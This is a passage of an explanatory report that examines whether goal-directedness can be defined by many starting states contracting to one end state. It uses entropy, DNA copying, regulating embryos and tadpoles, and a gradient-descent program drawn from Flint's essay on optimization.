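# Identifying goal-directed behaviour by many starting states that lead to one end state

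## What the criterion says and why people have held it

In the ordinary sense, a system is goal-directed when it behaves as if it were after something. A dog heads for the spot where it buried a bone, and a self-driving car finds its way to a car park through whatever traffic it meets. Biologists, philosophers and engineers have argued for more than a century about what such systems have in common and whether they literally have goals. One answer, which this report calls the contraction criterion, is that a system is goal-directed if and only if a broad set of starting states reliably leads to a narrow set of outcomes. Applying it requires knowing only where the system can start and where it ends up.

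The physicist Inés Samengo illustrates the idea with a football match in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017). The ball may start anywhere in the stadium, but the Argentine players kick and head it to Lionel Messi in front of the keeper, and it ends in the goal. Because attacks that start in different places all end there, somebody who arrives late and sees only the ball in the net cannot work out where the attack began.

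### States, maps and bits

A state describes a system at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. For the football it might be the position of the ball, or the positions and speeds of the ball and all the players. A map is a rule that takes each state to a later one. The online notebook *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* points out that a map must give some result for every state but may give the same result for two of them. A map that does so is many-to-one, and the shared end state does not reveal which starting state led to it.

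Entropy measures the uncertainty about which state a system is in. If state i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. When N states are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N.

Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits. A map that sends all eight to a single state leaves no uncertainty about which state the system is in, so the entropy falls by 3 bits. A map that merges them in pairs leaves four equally likely states, so the entropy falls by 1 bit. A map that only reshuffles the eight sends no two states to the same place, so the entropy stays the same and anyone who knows the rule can run it backwards.

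The size of the loss has a simple meaning. Write X for the start and f(X) for the end. Because the start fixes the end, uncertainty about the start splits into two parts, the uncertainty about the end and whatever doubt about the start remains once the end is known:

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X))

The last term is the fall in entropy. It is zero only if the end always gives the start away. This explains a remark of Samengo's that can sound backwards, that falling entropy means a loss of information. The spectator who sees a goal has gained information about where the ball is now. What has gone is the information about where it came from. (Physics at the finest level erases nothing, so on Samengo's account the record has passed to things outside the system that the observer is watching.)

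### From a goal to falling entropy, and back

Samengo argues that goals and falling entropy always go together. The first half of the argument starts from the flexibility of goal-directed agents, which reach their goals from many initial conditions and get round obstacles on the way. The map from initial to final states is therefore many-to-one, so entropy falls.

The end can include more than one state. Messi can score anywhere inside a frame 24 feet wide and 8 feet high, and players occasionally score own goals. Samengo holds that this variation comes nowhere near cancelling the fall in entropy, and two calculations support this. If a pitch is divided into 7,000 squares a metre across, and the ball is equally likely to start in any of them but ends in one of the seven just behind the goal line, the entropy drops from 12.8 bits to at most 2.8. Occasional failures also leave most of the drop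 intact. If eight equally likely starts lead to the goal nine times in ten, and otherwise to one of seven other states at random, the entropy still drops from 3 bits to 0.75.

This half is sound as long as the system does reach its goal from many starting states. A person who tries and always fails does not meet this condition.

The other half is the inference from falling entropy to a goal, which is much weaker than it looks. If a system reduces its entropy, Samengo writes, "a goal can be ascribed to the process". The goal is whatever restricted set of values the variables take at the end. The observer must first check that entropy falls. A car that drives once from one address to another may not be self-driving. The observer has grounds to credit it with a destination only if it reaches the same address from arbitrary starting points and in variable traffic.

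If the check succeeds, the final states are more concentrated than the initial ones, and an observer can call the place where they concentrate a goal, whatever the system is. Naming it this way shows only that somebody can describe the process as directed at that outcome, not whether the system has the goal in any sense beyond the description.

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry summed up a wide range of animal behaviour in the formula E + R = C, where the environment acts (E), the organism responds (R), and the two together yield a constant result (C). He accepted that organisms do this in many different situations, but denied that it shows them acting for the sake of C, because in the formula the stimulus already accounts for the response. Perry would say that an organism responds because of the result only if it acts when acting would lead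 to that result and otherwise does not.

A second difficulty is that the end states rarely pick out one goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that actual behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Wright took their goal to be a constant level of light, and the biological function of the movement to be a constant supply of oxygen, which varies with the sunlight. (Okasha corrects the biology, saying the benefit is more likely escape from predators.) In Wright's pond, light and oxygen settle into a narrow range together, so entropy falls for both and the fall doesn't show which is the goal. Wright's remedy was to experiment with artificial lamps, so that light and oxygen no longer varied together.

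That helps, and it suggests that a careful user of the criterion should vary the conditions as widely as possible, but it does not remove the problem. A ball in the goal is also less than eight feet off the ground, so no number of further attacks will show which of these outcomes the team is aiming for.

This would not much trouble Samengo, who holds that observers construct purposeful agents. Others have reached similar conclusions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure. If that is right, having a goal consists only in being usefully described as having one.

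The word "usefully" is an important qualification there, however. Samengo concedes that observers don't ascribe purposes to every system whose entropy falls, but do so when they see no evident source of the order or when the source would be too demanding to represent. So even on the view most favourable to the argument, falling entropy only makes the ascription possible, and whether anyone should make it depends on how much it improves prediction.

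### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Many starts, one end" can mean at least four things:

1. The map is many-to-one: at least two starting states lead to the same end state.
2. Entropy falls: there is less uncertainty about the state at the end than at the start.
3. The target set, meaning the states to which the system tends, is small relative to the basin of attraction, meaning all the states from which it gets there.
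4. The tendency survives perturbation: the system still reaches the target set after an outside change made while it is running.

Samengo moves directly from the first claim to the second. This step is nearly correct for a deterministic rule, but it doesn't establish how far entropy falls. For example, a map on a million equally likely states might merge two of them and leave all the others where they are. The map is many-to-one, but it lowers the entropy by only two millionths of a bit, from 19.93 bits. A criterion that used only the first claim would have to classify this system as goal-directed, though nobody would call it that.

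The fall in uncertainty also depends on the probabilities the observer assigns to the starting states, even when the rule does not change. With the same map, if the system always starts in one of the two merging states, with equal chance, uncertainty falls by one bit, to zero. If it never starts in either, uncertainty does not fall. For the map that sends eight states to one, uncertainty falls by 3 bits when the eight are equally likely, but by only about 0.11 bits if the system starts in the end state 99% of the time and in the other seven with equal chance otherwise. The number of bits therefore describes a system together with its assumed starting conditions, and is incomplete without them.

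A large fall in entropy doesn't guarantee a small target either. Suppose a map sends half of the million states to a single state and leaves the other half unchanged. If all starts are equally likely, entropy falls by about 9.5 bits, nearly half the initial amount. Yet the system can still end in any of 500,001 states, and from half of its starts it stays where it began. The word "reliably" in the contraction criterion has to exclude this case. The third claim does exclude it, because it covers every state in the basin. It also implies a minimum fall in entropy for the second claim. If all starts in the basin are equally likely, entropy must fall by at least log₂(basin size / target size).

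The AI safety researcher Alex Flint combined the third and fourth claims in a 2020 essay, *The ground of optimization*. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set from any state in a larger basin of attraction, and that continues to tend towards the same set despite perturbations. The contraction criterion borrows the essay's vocabulary, but Flint did not offer the definition as a test for goal-directedness. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimizing systems, and counts a tree as an optimizing system that is not such an agent.

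According to a review that appears beneath *The ground of optimization*, the fourth claim, about perturbations, is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin when perturbed must still reach the target. This is logically correct, provided that the basin includes every state from which the system reaches the target.

The difference between converging from many starting states and recovering from a disturbance still matters when testing a real system. Suppose eight starting states each lead through a different halfway state to the same end state. Eight undisturbed runs show a perfect contraction, but they give no evidence about whether the system would recover if someone pushed it, halfway through, into a state that none of the runs had visited. An experimenter who wants to know how far the basin extends has to disturb the system.

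The phrase "ends in" is also vague. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) makes it precise by requiring that an individual that enters its goal-state stay there for ever, and that the goal not change once attained. Mathematicians call a target of this kind an attractor. Real systems do not stay anywhere for ever, so in practice someone has to choose when to look, and a system that has contracted by noon may have spread out again by evening.

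### Ancestors

The idea long predates its connection with entropy. In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a reprint of a chapter from 1945, the marine biologist E. S. Russell (2018) listed among the marks of goal-directed activity that an organism may reach the same goal from different beginnings and that the end-state is more constant than the method. One of his examples is the number of red cells in a mammal's blood. After a severe haemorrhage the bone marrow makes new cells, and after a transfusion of extra blood the body destroys the surplus, so counts that start too low or too high both return to the same narrow normal range. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly puts the blood back, neither process takes place. Russell believed that no inorganic system shares this directiveness and that mechanism cannot explain it, so he would have disliked how later writers used the pattern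 he described.

Those writers wanted a definition that would also cover machines. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace two lines of thought, one behavioural and one mechanistic. In the behavioural line, Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that what distinguishes such a system is that it moves towards its goal under a variety of circumstances. The mechanistic line started in 1943 with the theory of negative feedback, in which a system senses how far it is from its goal and uses that information to reduce the distance.

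Ernest Nagel's account, which became the best known, is hard to classify. Lee and McShea group him with the mechanists because he explained goal-directedness by how a system's parts respond to one another. Okasha presents him as seeking a purely behavioural definition. Both descriptions are partly right, because Nagel started from what an observer can see, then added conditions on the parts to exclude cases such as a marble in a bowl.

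Two terms from this debate, persistence and plasticity, are still in use. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after being pushed off it. Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea illustrate both with a student on her way to a lecture. She shows persistence when she stops to greet a friend and then walks on, and plasticity because she gets to the lecture hall whether she sets out from the dining hall or from her dormitory. Plasticity is close to the contraction criterion itself, and persistence corresponds to the clause about perturbations.

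Lee and McShea also found a flaw in the older notion of plasticity. Sommerhoff and Nagel asked whether a system can reach the goal from a variety of starts. In one or two dimensions, with no walls or repelling forces, even something that moves at random will eventually reach any given spot. If it stops there, it has gone from many starts to one end without any tendency to move toward that end. Lee and McShea therefore measure how much longer the path gets as the starting distance grows. The contraction criterion needs a time limit on "reliably", because otherwise nearly anything that moves at random and has a stopping place will meet it.

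The link to lost information came from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, uses the word "equifinality" for different initial states that lead to the same final state, and adds that this implies "the destruction of variety". This covers most of the first half of Samengo's argument, but does not measure the lost information in bits. Heylighen and Joslyn also note that an ordinary stable equilibrium has this property, and they reserve the word "goal" for states that a system has to work to maintain.

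### The appeal of looking only at behaviour

Scientists have long been uneasy about talk of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists reasons drawn from the biologist Ernst Mayr and others. Such talk seems to invoke a special life-force, to require a future outcome to cause the present behaviour that leads to it, to conflict with mechanical explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none. Critics also complain that it can't be tested.

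The contraction criterion avoids all of these problems. It uses a set of starting states, a rule that carries each state forward in time, and a set of end states. Each step of a run causes the next, so the goal doesn't have to act from the future. The goal is a fact about all the runs together, namely that ordinary causes take the system to the same region wherever it starts. A system can qualify without a mind, an inner plan or a picture of the outcome. People can apply the criterion by varying the starting states, letting the system run and seeing how widely the end states are scattered.

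In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) makes the same case for treating a goal as an attractor, but only in systems far from equilibrium, which a flow of energy or matter keeps from settling into rest. Research on the idea continues. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated creatures that change course when disturbed, takes up Heylighen's proposal and leaves open whether a general measure of goal-directedness can be based on the shape of a basin alone.

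The criterion is also attractive because one test covers all of Samengo's examples, which range from DNA to owls to self-driving cars. Okasha sees this breadth as a warning. The explanation of how a tadpole becomes a frog has no bearing on how a salmon finds its native stream, and processes that share a reliable endpoint may have little else in common beyond the impression they make on us.

Nagel had a more specific reason for relying on behaviour. He argued that we confidently judge organisms to be pursuing goals even though we cannot observe the programs that control them, so our judgements must rest on what we can observe. Okasha answers that this confuses how we tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before they knew about atomic numbers, but its atomic number is what makes it gold. The criterion could still be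 useful as a sign of goal-directedness even if it fails as a definition, because one clear counterexample refutes a definition, whereas a sign only has to be right most of the time.

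## Copying DNA and growing an embryo

Samengo's first example of a goal, a cell copying its DNA, is one of the best cases for the contraction criterion. DNA is a chain of nucleotides, each carrying one of four bases (adenine, cytosine, guanine or thymine). Before a cell divides, the two strands of the double helix separate, and each serves as a template for a new partner. Loose nucleotides drift in the surrounding fluid in no particular order. An enzyme called DNA polymerase moves along the template and joins them up one at a time, pairing adenine with thymine and cytosine with guanine. The new strand ends up with the one sequence that matches the template, however the loose nucleotides were arranged at the start.

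### Two bits for every base

If nucleotides joined up at random, with all four bases equally likely, a strand n positions long could have any of 4ⁿ sequences, and its entropy would be 2n bits. Perfect copying from a template allows only one sequence, so the entropy falls by 2n bits, to zero. For ten positions, copying reduces about a million possible sequences to one.

Samengo points out that nucleotides of the same kind can still trade places in the finished strand. This makes the target set much larger but barely affects the result. Suppose an observer labels 100 nucleotides, 25 of each kind, and follows them into a strand that requires exactly 25 of each. They could line up in 100! orders, which is about 525 bits, but the finished strand allows only (25!)⁴ of these, about 335 bits. The reduction is 190 bits, close to the 200 that the simpler count gives.

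Copying errors matter even less. If the enzyme inserts a wrong base with probability e, and the three wrong bases are equally likely, the entropy left at each position is

H = −(1 − e) log₂(1 − e) − e log₂(e/3)

According to *Fidelity of DNA replication*, polymerases make a mistake about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 nucleotides. At the lower rate, H is about 0.0002 bits, so the fall is 1.9998 bits per position instead of 2. Cells then correct most of the mistakes. The polymerases that copy genomes usually have a second active site that cuts out a mismatched nucleotide soon after it is added (proofreading), and other proteins later repair mismatches in the finished strand.

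*Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* estimates that a human cell copying its 12.8 billion nucleotides would make roughly 120,000 errors with the polymerase alone, about 1,300 with proofreading, and about one per genome with mismatch repair as well. In microorganisms, the error rate ranges from one in a million to one in ten billion nucleotides, according to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*.

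If a human cell assembled its new DNA at random, the sequence entropy would be 25.6 billion bits. By the formula above, the polymerase alone reduces this to 2.5 million bits, proofreading reduces it to about 34,000, and repair reduces it to fewer than 50. Errors therefore pose no problem for the criterion here, but the size of the fall in entropy is a poor guide to how the process works. Finding and undoing mistakes is the part of copying that looks most like aiming at something, yet a cell without it would make 100,000 times as many errors and still achieve 99.99% of the fall in entropy.

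### Changing the template

Each template has exactly one matching strand, so the copy is enough to identify the template. Many starting arrangements of the loose nucleotides lead to the same copy, but different templates lead to different copies. Whether entropy falls therefore depends on what the observer varies and watches. The table assumes perfect copying and equally likely sequences.

| What varies | What the observer watches | Entropy before | Entropy after | Fall |
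|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose nucleotides | New strand | 2n | 0 | 2n |
| Loose nucleotides and template | New strand | 2n | 2n | 0 |
| Loose nucleotides and template | Both strands | 4n | 2n | 2n |

The contraction disappears in the middle row, although the enzyme works exactly as before. New strands collected from cells with unrelated templates would be as varied as strands assembled at random. The contraction returns when the observer tracks both strands, because copying always ends in one of the 4ⁿ matching pairs out of 16ⁿ possible pairs.

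The criterion requires a broad set of starting states but doesn't specify how they should differ, and in DNA copying that choice changes what counts as the goal. Samengo names the target DNA sequence as the goal, which is right only if the template stays the same. If the template varies too, the narrow outcome is a match between two strands, whatever their sequence. An experimenter could hold fixed whatever sets the goal and vary everything else, but would need to know in advance which part of the system sets the goal. The experimenter could instead vary everything and look for relations between variables, as well as single variables that end in a narrow range.

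That second approach would count many things as goal-directed. A given foot leaves the same print in soft mud whatever the surface looked like before, and different feet leave different prints, so mud would produce a table much like the one above. Nobody thinks that mud has the goal of matching feet. There is a better case for calling DNA copying goal-directed because it includes proofreading, but proofreading only corrects a base against the opposite strand. If a wrong base escapes repair until the next round of copying, it becomes part of a template, and the cell copies it as faithfully as any other base. Nothing in the copying process returns the sequence to what it was a few generations earlier.

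### Half an embryo

Growing embryos pose a different problem because the fertilised eggs of one species are much alike, and so are the larvae they grow into. Watching undisturbed embryos, however many, therefore gives little evidence of contraction from a wide set of starting states to a narrow set of end states. To test for contraction, an experimenter has to make the starting states differ.

In 1888, Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of two-celled frog embryos with a hot needle, and the surviving cells grew into half-embryos. He concluded that each cell's future was already settled at that stage. The biologist Hans Driesch agreed, and in 1891 he set out to confirm it in sea urchins by separating the two cells instead of killing one. As Kearl recounts in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch shook about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little sea water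 for five minutes, which freed only about ten cells. After several rounds he had about fifty, of which thirty survived the first few divisions. At first these divided like halves of a normal embryo, but by the next day they had become small, complete larvae. Jesse McClendon later got the same result with frogs, which suggests that the dead cell in Roux's embryos had held back the living one.

Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, repeated the experiment with a Japanese sea urchin and recorded how the half-embryos developed. A half-embryo grows into a flat sheet, the edges of the sheet rise to form a cup, and the cup closes into a ball. This is not a smaller version of the normal route. The regions that mark the front and rear of the body start at opposite poles, end up almost side by side as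 the ball forms, and are back at opposite poles six hours later.

The front region of a half-embryo forms from different cells than it does in a whole embryo. The researchers dyed the cells that normally become the front end, and in 79% of half-embryos they later found the dye in the side of the body. Gene activity in half-embryos resembled that of whole embryos at the cup stage, differed sharply when the ball formed, and was close to normal six to eight hours later. This is stronger evidence than Driesch had, because it shows half-embryos returning to the normal arrangement after differing greatly from it.

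The body axis re-formed in all 16 untreated half-embryos that the researchers checked in one experiment, and in 97% of those in another. When they blocked Wnt, a chemical signal that also helps to set up the axis in whole embryos, the axis failed to re-form in 7 of 16 half-embryos.

Recovery is less reliable over the whole course of development. Orlov, Timoshina and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres*, found that 60 to 90% of separated cells from green sea urchins reached at least the gastrula, the stage at which the gut begins to form. Quarter-embryos, made by separating the cells one division later, often developed abnormally. Of 160 separated frog cells, 120 reached the stage at which the nervous system begins to form, 60 became tadpoles, and only 14 of the tadpoles had normal proportions. These frog results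 required agarose wells shaped to fit the half-embryos. With an older culture method, none of 164 cells reached the nervous-system stage.

Rough handling and poor eggs account for some of these failures, but others show where the basin of attraction ends. *Nuclearization of β-catenin in ectodermal precursors confers organizer-like ability to induce endomesoderm* describes classical experiments in which embryologists cut unfertilised sea urchin eggs across the equator and fertilised both halves. The lower halves grew into nearly normal embryos, while the upper halves became hollow balls of cells with no gut. In sea stars, according to *Lineage tracing shows that cell size asymmetries predict the dorsoventral axis*, any cell from the two-cell or four-cell stage can form a larva, but at the eight-cell stage only the four lower cells can. A lower eighth of a sea star embryo is therefore inside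 the basin, while the upper half of a sea urchin egg is outside it. The outcome depends on which material the piece contains, not on size alone. In comb jellies and some other animals, substances from the mother fix the fate of cells early, so separated cells do not reorganise into whole animals.

### Deformed tadpoles

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin reported that tadpoles with misplaced facial organs could recover. They had interfered with a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, which caused a wide range of facial deformities. They measured the tadpoles' faces over time and found that some of the deformed features became normal before metamorphosis. Levin has since argued in *Bioelectric networks* that the organs take new paths, moving as far as they need to, and so form a normal face from many different starting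 positions.

Later experiments better show how often this happens. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues deformed tadpoles in four ways and scored their facial cartilage at several stages before metamorphosis. Among those exposed to the drug thioridazine, the share with severe defects fell from over 60% to 13%. Ethanol caused milder damage, and severe cases fell from 24% to 12%. Among tadpoles treated with a molecule that hinders cartilage formation, the share with malformed cartilage fell from about 80% to 43%. Those exposed to the drug ICI 118,551 hardly recovered, with 90 to 98% severely affected at every stage.

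Many of the tadpoles that failed to recover were missing pieces of cartilage. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but can't make a missing piece. A tadpole with two misshapen eyes sometimes corrected only one. In the same study, the position of the nostrils varied less among older tadpoles than among younger ones, whether normal or deformed, which is close to a direct measurement of contraction.

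Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that tadpoles cannot always correct a defect, even when all the parts are there. They compared tadpoles treated with thioridazine to tadpoles treated with ivermectin, a drug against parasites. The thioridazine tadpoles largely recovered a normal face, while over the same period the ivermectin tadpoles stayed deformed or got worse. In the ivermectin group, the eyes had a normal shape at the first measurement and an abnormal one at the second, and one of the jaw cartilages moved further from normal in every animal.

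So it is too broad to say that tadpoles recover from facial deformities. Many starting states lead to a normal face, but the limits depend on the cause of the deformity as well as its severity. Age can also set limits. The Allen Institute's *How do living creatures take shape* notes that frogs lose the ability to regrow lost body parts as they get older, whereas axolotls, a kind of salamander, can regrow limbs throughout adulthood.

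### A tree

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint imagines a tree growing in a sealed region a hundred metres across, and takes the target set to be every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree has reached its maximum size. This set includes many final forms, because the branches can divide in countless ways. Cutting off a branch changes which form the tree reaches, but it will still grow to full size. A tree cut off at the base can send up a new trunk.

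Flint argues that the target set is tiny compared with all possible arrangements of the same atoms, most of which are gas. The criterion instead compares the target set with the basin of attraction, which contains only arrangements that already include a living tree or a seed. The target set is probably small by that comparison too, because while the tree is young, much of the carbon that will become its wood is still in the air, where it can be arranged in vastly more ways than in wood.

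An observer who recorded only shape would reach the opposite conclusion. Acorns look much alike, but no two full-grown oaks have the same branches, so uncertainty about shape rises as oaks grow. Uncertainty about height falls if the observer starts with trees of mixed ages and waits until they all stop growing. Whether the same trees pass or fail therefore depends on which property the observer measures.

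A tree also has no separate part that controls the rest. When a robot moves a vase, the two are easy to tell apart, and a small change to the robot's memory can send the vase somewhere else. Flint concludes that DNA does not play the robot's role in a tree, because every cell has its own copy, changing a few copies makes little difference to the whole, and DNA can do nothing without the machinery of the cell around it. Making the tree grow leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. The lack of a controller makes it harder to locate anything in the tree that could be said to have the goal, but it does not count against the contraction criterion, which does not require one.

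### Directed or only reliable

The best reason for calling development goal-directed is that it corrects itself. Half-embryos form a front end from cells that would normally have become something else. Driesch's separated cells did not produce half-larvae, as they should have if an embryo just followed a fixed list of steps. Correction also seems to start when something is wrong and stop once it is fixed. Jones and colleagues found that genes involved in remodelling tissue were slightly more active only in tadpoles whose faces were recovering, and Levin, in *Infographic*, stresses that regrowth stops once the tissue has reached its target form.

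The case for calling this development merely reliable is that each step can be explained locally, without referring to the finished animal. Suzuki and colleagues interfered with several of the signals that cells use to coordinate development, and half-embryos still closed into a ball. They attribute the closing to individual cells changing shape and sticking to their neighbours. Signals from the rear then displace the front end, using machinery that whole embryos also have. On this view, half an embryo becomes a small whole one for much the same reason that half a drop of water becomes a small round drop.

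The ivermectin tadpoles give this side some support. If some mechanism were comparing each face with a normal one, the faces that were getting worse should have triggered the most remodelling, but the researchers detected none. However, the drug may have damaged whatever does the comparing. Jones and colleagues suspect that nerves play a part, because the nerves of the two groups looked very different.

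Local explanations don't settle whether the correction is goal-directed, though. Nerves and muscles also explain every step of a dog's walk to its buried bone, and most people would still say that the dog is after the bone. Evidence that the correction depends on how far the embryo is from its normal form would help, but so far that evidence is mixed.

In 1974 the biologist Ernst Mayr proposed a different test, based on what directs a process to its end. He called a process teleomatic if it reaches its end through physical law alone, as when a stone falls to the ground or hot iron cools, and teleonomic if it owes its direction to a program. By a program he meant coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it to a certain end. On this view, development is goal-directed because the genome contains a program for it, while the rounding of a water drop is not. The contraction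 criterion treats the two processes alike because both can go from many starting states to one end state. Applying Mayr's test requires looking inside the system for a program.

Experiments on embryos suggest that the program would have to include the way materials are distributed in the egg, as well as the genome. All eight cells of a young sea star embryo have the same genome, yet only four of them can form a larva. The upper half of a sea urchin egg has a genome once it has been fertilised, but it still becomes a hollow ball. The distribution of materials is a physical arrangement, not a code, but Mayr's definition allows for that because it covers information arranged in advance as well as coded information. He gave loaded dice as a very simple example, with the hidden weight as the program. But if a weight inside a die can be a program, it is hard to see why the curve of a bowl, which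 brings every marble to the same spot, should not be one too.

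## A square-root program, a cleared memory and a bottle cap

Computer code is a program in the most literal sense of Mayr's term, and anyone can work out exactly where each starting state leads in a short piece of code. The first example in Flint's *The ground of optimization* is a few lines of Python code that find the square root of two. The code stores a guess, x, and repeatedly changes it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is exactly two and positive otherwise.

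At each step the code calculates the slope of this quantity at the current guess, which is 4x(x² − 2), multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. Programmers call this method gradient descent. From a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the second guess is 1.004. Close to the answer, each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error. The code stops when the slope is within one hundred-millionth of zero, which takes about 1,300 steps.

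Flint considers what happens if somebody overwrites x while the code is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a central variable changed mid-run. This one calculates the slope at the new value and moves x back towards the square root of two. It keeps no record of earlier guesses, so changing x mid-run has the same effect as starting again from the new value. For this program, recovering from a disturbance is therefore the same ability as converging from many starting points.

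Flint adds that the disturbed run ends with the same answer, down to the last bit, if it is left to converge fully. The code as written stops slightly before that point, so a guess that rises from 1 ends just below the square root of two and one that falls from 2 ends just above it. The two answers agree to eight decimal places.

### Not every starting number works

Three things are wrong with Flint's claim that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever" and that the basin of attraction includes every value of x the computer can store.

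If x starts at zero, the slope is zero, so the code stops at once and returns zero. It also stops at any guess within about a billionth of zero. If x starts at −1, it moves steadily to minus the square root of two, which solves x² = 2 but is not the target Flint names. If x starts too far out, the steps overshoot by more each time. From 23, the next guesses are −25.5, 40.5, −225 and about 45,000, and three steps later the numbers are too large for Python to handle and the program crashes.

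All of this happens because each step multiplies the guess x by 1.008 − 0.004x². The multiplier is negative once x exceeds about 15.87, so the next guess has the opposite sign. Once x exceeds about 22.41, the multiplier is below −1, so the guesses also grow in magnitude.

| Starting x | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, at once |
| Above 0 and below 15.87 | √2 |
| 15.87 to 21.00 | −√2, after one change of sign |
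| 21.00 to 22.12 | √2, after two changes of sign |
| 22.12 to 22.41 | √2 and −√2 in alternating bands, each about a fifth as wide as the last |
| Above 22.41 | Nowhere: the guesses grow without limit |

Negative starts mirror positive ones. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives the outer limit and the first change of sign for the same rule in different units, and notes that the two basins are "not separated by sign". *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) proves that a start chosen at random inside the outer limit converges with probability one, while a start beyond it runs off to infinity. It tracks the error in x², so it counts reaching the positive or the negative root as the same success.

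Elsewhere in the essay, Flint says that gradient descent on a function with a single valley will certainly reach the bottom. The function here has two valleys with a hump between them at zero. A single valley would not guarantee this either, because with the same step size, gradient descent on x⁴ also diverges from starting points beyond about 22.4.

The share of starts that succeed depends on how they are counted. Python normally stores such numbers in a 64-bit format that packs them densely around zero and also extends to enormous sizes. If every storable number is equally likely, about half the starts crash the program, almost all of the rest are so close to zero that it stops immediately, and fewer than 1% lead to the square root of two. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 15, practically every start succeeds.

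The program is still an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but its basin is smaller than the one in the essay. Starting values between about a billionth and 15.87 all lead to an interval around √2 that is roughly a billionth wide. If the starting values are evenly spread, the entropy falls by at least 33 bits, by the basin-to-target formula given earlier. But finding where the basin ends requires doing the algebra or running the program from many starting values.

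The algebra is often much harder. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) studies programs that use gradient descent to split a number into a product of two vectors. Near the edge of the region where these programs converge, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can lead to a very different solution, so measuring the starting point more precisely does not make the outcome predictable. Adding a penalty for large values made the edge a fractal, with new detail at every magnification. By sampling a few thousand starting points in such a system, an experimenter could estimate the basin's size reasonably well but could not draw its outline.

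### A loop that writes zeros

A simpler program writes a zero into each of the n bits of a memory, over and over, forever. If all 2ⁿ possible contents are equally likely at the start, the memory has n bits of entropy before the first pass and none after it. If somebody later changes any of the bits, the next pass sets them back to zero.

This loop passes the contraction criterion more easily than the square-root program does. It has no starting value that makes it fail, no second solution and no outer limit. On a 64-bit memory, the size that Python uses for x, it removes all 64 bits of entropy. The square-root program can remove at most about 57 bits when it starts inside its basin, because the basin contains fewer than one in a hundred of the possible values.

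The loop could repeatedly write 1.41421356 over x instead of zeros. It would then reach the same target as Flint's program in one step from every start, and it would recover from every change to x. Anyone who judged the two only by their starting and final states would have to rank the loop above Flint's program, even though the loop does no calculation.

Most people would say, I think rightly, that a loop like this is not after anything.

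The square-root program at least calculates each change from the current value of x, whereas the loop never reads the memory it overwrites. If that judgement is correct, the loop is a false positive, a system that the criterion wrongly counts as goal-directed. A defender could answer that the loop has the goal of a blank memory because its programmer wanted one. But that goal is the programmer's, and an identical loop produced by a typing error would behave the same way. Mayr's test doesn't distinguish the two systems, since both literally run on a program.

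A similar case came up in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. A few scattered live cells on an otherwise empty board die out, so the board recovers from small disturbances. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), which turns some of Flint's ideas into exact definitions for the grid, originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system. The writers withdrew this when they noticed that any finite pattern recovers from stray cells in the same way and would also qualify.

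### What the number of bits measures

When all contents are equally likely, the number of bits the clearing loop removes depends only on the size of the memory. Doubling the memory doubles this number, although the instructions stay the same.

The fall in entropy does not measure how hard the target was to find. Suppose a program works for a year on whether a mathematical conjecture is true, then records the answer in a single bit. However difficult the problem, that bit can lose at most one bit of entropy. A loop that blanks a photograph on a phone removes millions. (Either way, the surroundings have to take up the lost entropy, usually as heat.)

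The number is also easy to inflate. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that adding variables that reset to zero at every step can make the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size. Attaching a memory-clearing loop to a thermostat would make the combined system contract far more, without making the thermostat any better at controlling the temperature.

### Yudkowsky's measure and the bottle cap

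Flint was partly responding to an older way of putting a number on optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with the preferences of some agent or process, ranks all possible outcomes by them, and asks what share of the outcomes are at least as good as the one that occurred:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as preferred / all outcomes)

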